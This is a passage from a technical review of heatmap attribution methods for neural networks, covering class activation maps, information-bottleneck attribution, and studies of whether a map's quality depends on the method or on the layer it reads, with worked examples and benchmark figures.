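| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | (6.5, 1.5) |
| LIFT-CAM | 1.33 | 0.67 | (6, 2) |

The LIFT-CAM weights also add up to 2, and they equal the Shapley values whenever the later layers are linear, as in a ResNet.

This exactness applies to the channel contributions, not to the heatmap. A channel's contribution already depends on how active it is, and the heatmap formula then multiplies that contribution by the channel's activations. In the first example, where CAM is exact, LIFT-CAM gives the channels weights of 2 and 1 and produces the map (9, 3). This map has the same proportions as CAM's only because both channels have the same average activation. In general, both LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM give strongly active channels extra weight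 by counting their activation twice.

### Masking the image with its own channels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, test each channel on the image itself. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Enlarge a channel to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by this mask and run the result through the network.
3. Record the class logit, and repeat for every channel.
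4. Convert the logits to weights with a softmax over the channels.

The softmax greatly exaggerates differences between channels. If one channel's masked image gets a logit 3 points higher than another's, its weight is about 20 times as large. All the weights are positive, so no channel can count as evidence against the class. Wang and colleagues found that the softmax was necessary for telling classes apart. When they used the raw logits as weights on a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals.

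They objected that gradients vanish where the network's response is flat, as in the last example, and that Grad-CAM's weights can put channels in the wrong order. In their illustration, the channel with the highest weight covered an animal's head, but keeping only that region raised the class score less than keeping the regions of two channels with lower weights. This comparison is not quite fair, because Grad-CAM multiplies each weight by the channel's activations, so a channel with a high weight can still contribute little if it is weakly active.

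Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the half of each picture with the highest heatmap values. The class probability fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test somewhat favours Score-CAM, because Score-CAM computes its weights by a similar procedure.

Score-CAM is partly a perturbation method, and it runs the network on the kind of unnatural image that Du and colleagues blame for artefacts. Ablation-CAM leaves the image intact but gives the later layers unusual activations. Both methods are slow because, as *Cluster-CAM* (2023) points out, they need hundreds or even thousands of forward passes for each image. *Cluster-CAM* reduces the number by grouping similar channels and testing each group together.

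### What the family gains

Grad-CAM is much faster than occlusion or a mask search, and its maps differ clearly between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues showed crowdworkers heatmaps of pictures with two kinds of object and asked which object each map was for. With guided back-propagation, the workers answered correctly 44% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers multiplied the same maps by Grad-CAM's maps, the figure rose to 61%.

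The maps contain little noise because the signal stops at a deep layer. Draelos and Carin attribute the speckle in pixel gradients to gradients breaking up as they pass down through many layers. Interpolating a coarse grid smooths the maps further.

To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion, which measures the effects of covering parts of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided back-propagation. Grad-CAM agreed best with occlusion, but the agreement was still weak.

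Even so, the maps can help find faults in a network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network reached only 82% accuracy on more balanced pictures, and Grad-CAM showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%, and in their examples the maps marked white coats and stethoscopes. Balancing the data would probably have helped even without the maps, but the maps gave them a reason to balance it by gender.

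### What happens below the chosen layer

CAM starts from activations that the rest of the network has already produced. In the two-position example, it shows that the left position supplied three quarters of the logit, but not which pixels gave channel 1 its activation of 4 or what pattern that channel detects. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a huge leap of trust" to treat a score in the grid as a score for the matching part of the image, but adds that the step is roughly justified because convolutions preserve location. HiResCAM's guarantee has the same limit because it applies to grid cells, not pixels.

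Choosing an earlier layer would leave less of the network unexplained, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps became progressively worse at earlier layers. Later methods, such as LayerCAM, combine several layers. A later section compares the effect of the choice of layer with that of the choice of method.

A coarse map also can't show which features make a cat a "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues addressed this with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the map by the output of guided back-propagation to add details such as stripes and ears. But guided back-propagation fails the randomisation check, and Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM fails it too.

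The heatmap doesn't show the probability the network assigns to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a boxer dog and a cat so that VGG-16 assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". Grad-CAM still marked the dog for "boxer" and the cat for "tiger cat". They take this as a sign of robustness, but scaling every map to a maximum of 1 also hides the practically zero probability that the network now assigned to both animals.

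### Explaining the difference between two classes

A network picks the class with the highest logit, so a feature that raises two logits equally doesn't affect which of the two is higher. CAM and Grad-CAM still highlight such features because they explain one logit at a time. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. On a picture of a grosbeak, the maps for the two species were nearly identical and covered the blue body, although the species differ mainly in wing colour.

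Finer-CAM explains the target's logit minus γ times the logit of a similar class d, so each channel's weight becomes

α_k(c) − γ · α_k(d).

In the first example, suppose a rival class has weights of 1 and 0, so it uses channel 1, as the target does, but not channel 2. With γ = 1, the new weights are 0 and 0.5, and the map changes from (4.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 1.5). Its mean of 1 equals the difference between the target's logit of 3 and the rival's logit of 2. The peak is now on the right, where the distinguishing channel is most active. Zhang and colleagues use a smaller γ of 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes. Finer-CAM uses the classifier's weights for the rival class, so it doesn't require an image of that class.

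The Finer-CAM paper tested its method on a bird classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The test covered the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured how much more the target class's probability fell than the rival class's. The difference was 0.192 for Finer-CAM and 0.174 for Grad-CAM. It rose to 0.198 when Finer-CAM compared the target only with the second most likely class, which amounts to optimising the measure directly. Comparing the target with the fourth most likely class brought no gain over Grad-CAM. The ordinary deletion test, which measures only the target class, gave the methods nearly equal scores (0.076 against 0.079). The improvement is small and depends on choosing a close rival.

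Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, present SyCAM, a system that searches through possible expressions for α_k and keeps the one that scores best on a given measure of quality. When they chose the insertion test, for which Score-CAM was the best existing method in one example, SyCAM found a formula that behaved much like Score-CAM. When they chose agreement with hand-marked regions on chest X-rays, it found one whose maps fit those regions better than the older methods' maps did. As Luque-Cerpa and colleagues acknowledge, using this second measure means assuming that the network uses the marked region, so a formula chosen this way may make a network look as if it reasons like a doctor when it doesn't.

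*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers since 2016 that develop or analyse class activation maps, leaving out those that only apply them. It describes a shift from explaining one class score at one coarse layer to methods that combine layers, compare classes or work with transformers and large pretrained models. For example, gScoreCAM explains how well an image matches a text prompt in CLIP. It uses gradients to select the most promising channels and tests only those as Score-CAM would, which makes it about eight times faster than Score-CAM. Feature Activation Mapping explains the list of numbers that a network produces for an image, so it can be used when none of the training classes fits.

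Eshghi and colleagues conclude that these maps "should not be treated as interchangeable heatmaps", because they measure different things. Grad-CAM shows which features would raise a class's score if they became slightly stronger, Score-CAM shows which regions maintain the score when the rest of the image is masked, and Finer-CAM shows which features favour one class over another. Some recent methods also use a second model, such as the segmentation model SAM, to make the maps follow object outlines more closely. Eshghi and colleagues warn that the resulting maps partly reflect what SAM has learned about objects, not only what the classifier used.

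## How can the information passing through a layer be measured?

An alternative to weighting a layer's channels is to replace part of the layer's signal with random noise and measure how much of the signal the classification can do without. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to produce a heatmap with scores in bits. Its method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), looks for a version of the layer that passes on as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the image to the later layers.

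### Mixing a layer with noise

Let R be the activations of the chosen layer. IBA replaces them with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1 and its own random noise ε, drawn from a normal distribution with that activation's mean and variance over many images. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise. Each noisy value therefore stays in the range that later layers normally receive. The combinations of values may still be unnatural, because the noise is independent across units.

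The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts λ to minimise

L_CE + β · L_I.

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives the chosen class a high probability. The second term estimates how much information passes through the layer, and β sets its weight. IBA therefore penalizes information kept in the layer, whereas Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask penalizes the area deleted from the image.

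### One unit, in bits

IBA measures the information with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It compares the distribution of Z for this image with that of pure noise. Both are normal, so for an activation r and noise with mean μ and variance σ² the divergence is

D = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²(r − μ)²/σ²] − ½.

If the noise has mean 0 and variance 1, the activation is 2, and λ = 0.5, then D = 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.818 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Dividing by ln 2 converts this to 1.18 bits. With λ = 0, the divergence is 0. At λ = 0.5, an activation of −2 would also give 1.18 bits, and an activation of 0 would give 0.46 bits, whereas a unit with zero activation adds nothing to a class activation map.

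Each position's score in the heatmap is the sum of the divergences over all channels. In one of Schulz and colleagues' examples, monkeys' faces score up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree scores close to zero.

### Why the score is an upper bound

The quantity that IBA tries to estimate is the mutual information between R and Z, which is the average over images of the divergence between P(Z|R) and P(Z). P(Z) is the distribution of Z over all images, and nobody can compute it for a real network. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simpler distribution Q(Z), which treats every unit as normal and independent of the others. The error this causes follows from splitting the logarithm inside the divergence:

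log [p(z|r)/p(z)] = log [p(z|r)/q(z)] − log [p(z)/q(z)].

Averaging both sides gives

I(R; Z) = E[D(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

IBA keeps the first term on the right and drops the second, which is a divergence. Because a divergence is never negative, the resulting estimate can be too high but not too low.

If a unit's activations are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is 0.5, the average IBA score is 0.64 bits, but the true mutual information is 0.50 bits. The score is too high because Q has a variance of 1, while Z has a variance of 0.5. Adding a second channel that is an exact copy of the first, with its own noise, raises the IBA total to 1.28 bits, although the two channels together carry only 0.79 bits. Channels in real networks overlap considerably, so the totals in a heatmap are probably well above the true amounts.

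The bound also holds only for the average over images. The score for a single image is one term of that average and could be too low. This doesn't affect scores of zero, because D is zero only when λ is zero, whatever the true distribution of Z.

### What a score of zero guarantees

If a region scores zero, the network does not need information from it to make its prediction, because the later layers could still classify the image when they received only noise there. Schulz and colleagues add that the network might still use the region when no noise is present. For example, either dog in a picture of two dogs may be enough for the label, so IBA can discard one even if the unaltered network relies on both.

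Some conditions apply to the guarantee in practice:

- The prediction has to survive the noise. With k as the number of activations in the layer, a price of β = 100/k cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 42.7%, so many regions that scored close to zero at that price may have been needed.
- The optimiser sets λ through a sigmoid function, which never quite reaches zero, so real maps contain scores near zero and the guarantee covers them only approximately.
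- The guarantee covers cells of the layer's grid, not the pixels beneath them, which the network may still need for neighbouring cells.

The map can also show what would support a label that the unaltered network did not rank first. The noise is optimised using the correct label, so it can remove evidence against that label. At β = 10/k, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0% without noise to 98.4% with it, so this applies to more than a fifth of the images.

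### Fitting the noise to one image or to many

The per-sample version fits λ to each image separately. It starts at λ ≈ 0.993, so nearly everything passes, and takes 10 optimisation steps. Each step uses 10 copies of the image with different noise, for 100 runs in total. Because the noise is random, the maps can vary slightly between attempts.

The readout version trains a second, small network to predict λ. Its input is the classifier's activations at five depths, from an early convolutional block to the final layer, with each grid resized to fit the bottleneck. Once trained, it predicts λ for a new image without a search. But it doesn't receive the label, and with β = 10/k the classifier's accuracy fell to 66.0%. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-sample version, which also did better in their tests.

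Without smoothing, the per-sample search produced maps with a grid pattern. The pattern arose because pooling and convolutions with a stride of two ignore parts of their input, and the search exploited these gaps. Schulz and colleagues removed the pattern by blurring λ during the search, so this search needed smoothing too, even though it works on an intermediate layer.

### Five out of six settings

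Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the degradation test, they replaced square tiles of the image with a constant value, once starting with the highest-ranked tiles and once with the lowest. The score is the area between the two resulting curves of class probability, and random maps score zero. In the box test, they measured what share of the n highest-scoring pixels lay inside a labelled box of n pixels.

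| Test | Per-sample IBA (β = 10/k) | Readout IBA | Grad-CAM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.565 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| ResNet-50, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.577 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| VGG-16, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.555 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| VGG-16, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.536 | 0.517 | 0.576 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
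| ResNet-50, boxes | 0.620 | 0.484 | 0.465 | 0.468 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| VGG-16, boxes | 0.593 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.441 (LRP) |

Per-sample IBA won five of the six comparisons. It lost only on ResNet-50 with the larger tiles, and a lower β narrows that gap to 0.573 against 0.577. Its wins in the degradation test are also narrow, and Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's layer, β and smoothing by searching for the best degradation score, while they ran the other methods with their inventors' settings. Its lead in the box test is much larger, at 0.152 for both networks, but that test measures localisation and used only images whose boxes covered less than a third of the picture.

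Guided Grad-CAM, the strongest of the other methods in the degradation test, fails the randomisation check described earlier. Randomising the last layer's weights did change IBA's maps, lowering their similarity to the originals by about 0.4 on average, on a scale where identical maps score 1.

Choosing the bottleneck's depth involves a compromise, because a deeper bottleneck has a coarser grid, and enlarging that grid makes the heatmap blurrier. Schulz and colleagues placed theirs at a middle layer of each network, where the activations retain their location.

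### Carrying the bottleneck down to the pixels

An early layer would give sharper maps, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that IBA works badly there. IBA assumes that activations are normally distributed, which is reasonable in deep layers but less so in layers closer to the image. In early layers, IBA therefore overestimates the information, and the search removes too much. In one example, a broom faded from the VGG-16 map as they moved the bottleneck from the fourth convolutional block to the first.

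Their method, InputIBA, uses a deep layer to find a mask for the pixels:

1. Run ordinary IBA at a deep layer and keep the resulting noisy activations Z*.
2. Search for a pixel mask λ_G, with its own noise, such that the masked image produces the same distribution of activations at that layer. A second network, trained to tell the two sets of activations apart, guides the search.
3. Run the bottleneck search again on the pixels with a new mask Λ, using λ_G to set the price of each pixel. The final Λ is the heatmap.

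The second step resembles the first search in guided feature inversion, but its target is different because IBA has already used noise to replace much of the information that isn't needed to predict the class.

In the third step, a pixel that λ_G blocks completely has the same divergence as in ordinary IBA, while a pixel that λ_G lets through completely has a divergence of zero. A divergence of zero can therefore mean that the pixel passed through unchanged. InputIBA's guarantee has to rest on the mask itself, because the network received only noise where Λ is zero. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula still treats pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels are not.

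On VGG-16, InputIBA beat IBA and five other methods on the insertion and deletion tests. It also scored 0.476 on a localisation measure that penalises attribution spread outside the labelled box, against 0.356 for IBA and 0.283 for Grad-CAM. This measure favours fine-grained maps, and guided back-propagation scored 0.421 even though it is insensitive to the later layers.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the top-ranked pixels from the small CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network on the rest. If a map is good, the retrained network should perform worse. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than InputIBA on this test, but the difference disappeared when Zhang and colleagues smoothed InputIBA's maps. So at least part of a coarse map's success here comes from its smoothness. Computing one InputIBA map for VGG-16 takes 24 seconds.

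### Words, and layers of a transformer

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied IBA to BERT. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), so summing the divergences over the list gives one score per token. They placed the bottleneck after layer 9 of 12, deleted the 11% of tokens with the highest scores, and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. They compared IBA with integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered copies of a text.

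| Task | IBA | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| The same, on other kinds of text (MNLI, mismatched) | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

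By this measure, IBA came last of the three on news topics, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as better on all their datasets. On film reviews, the bottleneck worked best after layers 1, 8 and 9. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the tokens are still distinct at layer 1, while layers 8 and 9 hold most of what the prediction needs. By layer 9, each position has also taken in information from other tokens, so its score only roughly reflects the word at that position.

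In recurrent networks, positions in a hidden layer may not match the input words at all. Zhang and colleagues applied IBA to a hidden layer of a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and in their example it gave nearly every word a high score. InputIBA, which scores the input directly, picked out the relevant words.

*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) places bottlenecks in several layers at once because maps from different layers can disagree. Its method, CoIBA, gives each image patch a single λ that applies to all the patch's channels and to every layer from the 4th to the 12th. Each bottleneck passes its noisy output to the next layer, which adds noise again. A patch can score zero only if the network can do without it at every one of these layers.

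Setting a separate penalty for each layer would need a long search, so Hong and colleagues penalise only the information passing through the first bottleneck. They argue that this amount is at least as large as the average over all the bottlenecks. The data processing inequality supports part of the argument, because a later layer can't recover what the first bottleneck removed from the image. But Hong and colleagues measure the information shared between neighbouring layers, which includes noise passed on from the earlier layer. The inequality alone doesn't limit this amount, so the bound seems to need further assumptions about the layers.

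On a standard vision transformer, CoIBA scored better than single-layer IBA in both the deletion test (13.0 against 17.2, lower is better) and the insertion test (62.6 against 59.1, higher is better). On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures whose important parts are known, CoIBA scored 0.90 overall, compared with 0.81 for IBA and 0.88 for the best other method. Running IBA separately at each layer and combining the maps helped only when the network was confident of its prediction. CoIBA also helped when the network was uncertain, and it required one search instead of one per layer.

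### Images matched with text

Models such as CLIP convert an image and a text into two lists of numbers and compare them, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. In *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) therefore replaced the class label in IBA with similarity to the text when explaining the image, and with similarity to the image when explaining the text. They call this method M2IB.

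Wang and colleagues also simplified the comparison distribution Q to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for every unit, regardless of the layer's own statistics. A unit consisting entirely of noise therefore scores zero only if the noise also has a variance of 1, and they treat the noise variance as a setting to tune.

On chest X-rays with a written finding, the overlap between M2IB's maps and the regions experts marked was 22.6%, barely above the 21.6% for plain gradients. M2IB did much better when Wang and colleagues removed the highlighted parts and retrained the model, which raised the loss by 38.7%, compared with 25.5% for plain gradients. They acknowledge that the maps depend on β, the noise and the layer, and sometimes cover only part of an object, such as a stretch of a bridge.

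Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object to this dependence on β and to the randomness of the noise. They add that a divergence is never negative, so it can't mark features that count against a match, and that it measures what gets through the layer rather than its effect on the output. Their method, NIB, multiplies all the activations z by a single λ, lets the noise shrink to nothing, and adds up the effects as λ goes from 0 to 1:

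A_i = Σ_c ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂z̃_ic) · z_ic dλ, with z̃ = λz.

Here S is the similarity between image and text, i is the position and c is the channel. This is the formula for integrated gradients, applied to a layer's activations with a baseline of zero. It resolves all four objections, but it no longer restricts information. Without noise, halving every activation loses no information, because doubling restores the original values. NIB's scores are shares of the similarity, so the guarantee attached to zero bits doesn't apply to them.

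In tests that keep only the highlighted part of the input, NIB did better than M2IB. On web images with captions, the average loss of similarity for images was 0.94 with NIB and 1.12 with M2IB. For text, it was 0.27 with NIB and 1.71 with M2IB. NIB was also more than twice as fast.

Both methods assume that the text describes the image. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, point out that M2IB's search raises the similarity for any image-text pair, so it produces a confident map even for an unrelated caption. TIB adds a small network that estimates how unreliable each pair is. When the estimate is high, TIB gives less weight to matching the text and increases the noise. In their examples, the maps for completely mismatched pairs are largely suppressed.

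Huang and colleagues also measured how well the maps overlapped with labelled objects, using both correct and deliberately altered captions:

| Caption | TIB | M2IB | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.3% | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Altered | 11.8% | 8.7% | 7.1% |

Replacing the learned estimate with a fixed or random one made TIB worse on their masking tests, so the learned estimate seems to matter. NIB did worse than M2IB on overlap but slightly better when Huang and colleagues masked web images. The ranking of these two methods depends on whether the test measures how well they find the object or how well they preserve the model's output.

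## Does the advantage come from the method or from the layer it reads?

When researchers compare Grad-CAM with a gradient map, they usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and the gradient at the pixels. This changes both the method and the layer, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, separated the two by applying every method at the same layers. Their results suggest that much of the advantage in finding objects comes from the layer. The method still matters because some methods mark regions that had no influence on the score.

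### What a deeper layer gains and gives up

Rao and colleagues used 448-by-448-pixel images. VGG-19's last convolutional layer represents such an image as a 28-by-28 grid and ResNet-152's as a 14-by-14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square 16 or 32 pixels wide. A Grad-CAM map at that layer explains only the layers after it, which are three fully connected layers out of 19 in VGG-19 and one linear layer out of 152 in ResNet-152. A gradient map at the pixels has the much harder task of accounting for the whole network.

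The most useful layer may be an intermediate one. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) examined a network that outlines tumours in microscope images of stained tissue. Their map at the input showed mostly edges and noise. The map at the last convolutional layer of the network's first half covered the whole tumour, which the network's output already shows. An early block gave a map of single cell nuclei, and the middle blocks gave maps of the structures that the nuclei form. The maps from the early and middle blocks give some indication of which cells the network relies on, but only if each position in a hidden layer still corresponds to the same spot in the image, which Herdt and colleagues acknowledge they assume.

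### Grids of four photographs

Both of the main tests by Rao and colleagues use a two-by-two grid of photographs. In the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which they took from earlier work, the photographs show four different classes. The network must have classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. It then processes the whole grid, and the method under test explains the score of one class. The result is the share of positive attribution that falls in the right cell:

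L_i = (positive attribution in cell i) / (positive attribution in all four cells).

If the cells receive 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first cell's share is 0.6. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

The whole cell counts as correct, so a map isn't penalized for marking the background behind an object, whereas it would be in a test with labelled boxes. But a low score can still result from the network rather than the explanation method. In a grid with two species of dog, occlusion marked both animals, and the network's score for the first dog did depend on features of the second.

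The second test, DiFull, removes this ambiguity by processing each photograph separately up to the last convolutional layer and giving each cell its own classifier, which receives only that cell's features. The other three photographs can't affect the score, so any attribution they receive is an error. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, which catches methods that mark both when the score depends on only one. DiPart, a milder version that lets some information cross between cells, gave similar results.

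A faithful method should pass DiFull, but an unfaithful one could pass too, because DiFull can't test whether the attribution inside the right cell is correct.

The 2022 study used VGG-11 and ResNet-18. In the 2024 version, Rao and colleagues switched to VGG-19 and ResNet-152, added LRP, and checked the trends on five more networks. They generated 2,000 attributions per method for each test, and applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

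### Similar scores at the same layer

The table summarises their findings. RISE, in the last row, runs the network on randomly masked copies of the image and gives more weight to masks that keep the class score high.

| Method | GridPG at the input | GridPG at the last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | poor | about as good as Grad-CAM | nearly perfect at every layer |
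| Grad-CAM | very poor | good | marks both copies of the class |
| LRP, with well-chosen rules | good | good | nearly perfect at every layer |
| Occlusion | weaker than at the last layer | good | good, slightly worse at later layers |
| RISE | poor | poor | poor |

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave positive scores outside the right cell almost as often as inside it when applied at the pixels. When applied at the last convolutional layer, both localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly at earlier layers. Most class activation methods had median scores at the input below 0.25, the score of a uniform map, because they highlighted edges in all four photographs. Across the seven networks, integrated gradients and gradient times input improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM improved only near the end.

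For ResNet-152, the methods agree at the last layer largely because only average pooling and one linear layer follow it. Gradient times activation, Grad-CAM, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero therefore produce the same map up to a constant factor, apart from negative values, which GridPG ignores. The same is true of the other networks in the study except VGG-11 and VGG-19. In those two, several layers with ReLUs follow the last convolution, so the methods could have disagreed, and their similar scores are more informative.

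However, reading a deep layer isn't enough on its own. The plain gradient and guided back-propagation still performed poorly at the last layer. In networks that end with average pooling, the gradient there is the same at every position, so it carries no location information. That information has to come from the activations, and the gradient methods that did well all multiply the gradient by them.

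DiFull also reveals a difference that GridPG misses. Two methods can read the same layer and find objects equally well but differ in faithfulness. Suppose a channel responds to dogs and has an activation of 4 at both the left and right positions, but the score depends only on the left. The gradient is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Gradient times activation gives the map (4, 0), which is correct. Grad-CAM first averages the two gradients to 0.5 and returns (2, 2), which is why it marked both copies of the repeated class.

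### Blurring the pixel map

The layer's coarse grid could explain part of the advantage. Rao and colleagues tested this by blurring the pixel maps of integrated gradients and gradient times input with a Gaussian kernel. On VGG-19, integrated gradients at the input, blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide, beat Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though the blurred map still explains the whole network.

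Blurring helps because it lets positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose four pixels in the right cell have scores of 5, −3, 4 and −2, and four pixels in another cell have scores of 4, −5, 3 and −4. The positive scores add up to 9 and 7, so the right cell has 56% of the positive total. Averaging within each cell gives 1 and −0.5, which raises the right cell's share to 100%. The pixel map already contained the location information, but noise kept it from showing in the GridPG score.

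The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table shows the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's GridPG scores at the last layer and each method's scores at the input. The blurred columns use the kernel that gave the highest correlation.

| Network | Integrated gradients | Blurred | Gradient times input | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
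| ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

On ResNet-152, blurring improved integrated gradients but did not systematically improve gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which centres the activations on zero and so scrambles the signs of their contributions. They checked this on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, and blurring didn't help gradient times input there either.

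The winning kernel is wider than a 224-pixel grid cell. The result therefore concerns only rough location, and so much blurring destroys the fine detail that is the main reason for explaining individual pixels. It also spreads some attribution into neighbouring cells, which slightly lowered the DiFull scores. Still, the experiment shows that a heatmap can locate an object without explicitly using a deep layer.

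### LRP at the pixels

LRP localised well at every depth, including the input, but only with some settings. Rao and colleagues varied a parameter, γ, that gives extra weight to positive contributions in the convolutional layers. At γ = 0 the rule is ε-LRP, and as γ grows it approaches the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative contributions. LRP localised well at every depth when γ was 0.1 or more, but poorly when it was 0.01 or less, especially at the input.

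They think suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs of the relevance at the last layers. A region with positive relevance there stays positive down to the input, so the pixel map keeps the deep layer's good localisation. This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that such rules lose much of the information that distinguishes classes. It also means LRP's success at the input isn't independent evidence for input-level methods, since the object's location still comes from the last layers.

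The same rule, the z⁺-rule, can fail badly on a network that computes the same function. Rao and colleagues gave a DiFull network another layer with two extra units that collect the activations of the disconnected cells. The two units contribute equal and opposite amounts, so the output doesn't change. The z⁺-rule follows only the positive contribution, so it assigned nearly all the relevance to photographs that could not affect the score.

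### What a defender of deep representations can answer

These results weaken one common argument for representation-based methods. When Grad-CAM locates objects better than a pixel gradient does, the gap is weak evidence for Grad-CAM's way of weighting channels, because simply multiplying gradient by activation at the same layer works about as well.

A defender can reply that this product is itself a representation-based method, because it builds its map from deep activations. Its success therefore supports the view of Du and colleagues that those activations help. The results count only against the further claim that the channels need a special combination, such as the one guided feature inversion searches for. Guided feature inversion also depended heavily on the layer it used, with localisation errors between 38.2% and 54.0% on the same network.

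The blurred maps are a harder objection to answer, because they match Grad-CAM without using any layer's activations as a map. A defender of deep layers could point out that blurring works less well in networks with batch normalisation. They could also call finding the right photograph in a grid a crude test of an explanation, but much of the evidence for deep layers comes from similar tests, so this criticism would weaken their own case too.

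### Getting more out of the early layers

Early layers have finer grids and leave less of the network unexplained, so several researchers have tried to make them usable. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) explain why Grad-CAM fails at these layers. Grad-CAM averages the gradient across positions, which gives every position the same channel weights, so only the activations can distinguish one position from another. If an early channel responds to dogs and cats alike, the map will show both. In ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did worse at most earlier layers than always pointing at the centre of the image.

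LayerCAM avoids the averaging. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) describes it as multiplying each activation by its own gradient, with negative gradients set to zero. This is close to HiResCAM, except that LayerCAM removes evidence against the class before adding the channels together.

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Relevance-CAM*, kept a single weight per channel but replaced the averaged gradient with the channel's total LRP relevance. To make the weights depend more on the class, they start with positive relevance for the target class and spread an equal amount of negative relevance over all the others. They measured how well the maps overlapped with labelled boxes on 2,000 images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, with 1 meaning a perfect match:

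| Layer | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Block 2 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Block 3 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Block 4 (last) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

At the last block the methods tie, which agrees with the results of Rao and colleagues. At the first block, Relevance-CAM scores two and a half times as high as Grad-CAM, so the choice of method matters much more in early layers. Relevance-CAM's advantage is smaller in VGG-16. When Lee and colleagues kept only the half of the pixels ranked highest at VGG-16's third pooling layer, the class probability still fell by 72% with Relevance-CAM, compared with 85% with Grad-CAM.

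Lee and colleagues conclude that even the first block of ResNet-50 extracts class-specific information. They reason that LRP supplies only one number per channel, so the shape of the map has to come from the early activations. In one picture, the first-block maps for "zebra" and "elephant" already covered different animals. But a channel that detects stripes would separate the two without representing zebras, and LRP would give it a high weight because later layers use stripes to recognise zebras. The result shows that early channels can separate objects once the later layers have determined which channels matter.

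### Adding maps from several layers

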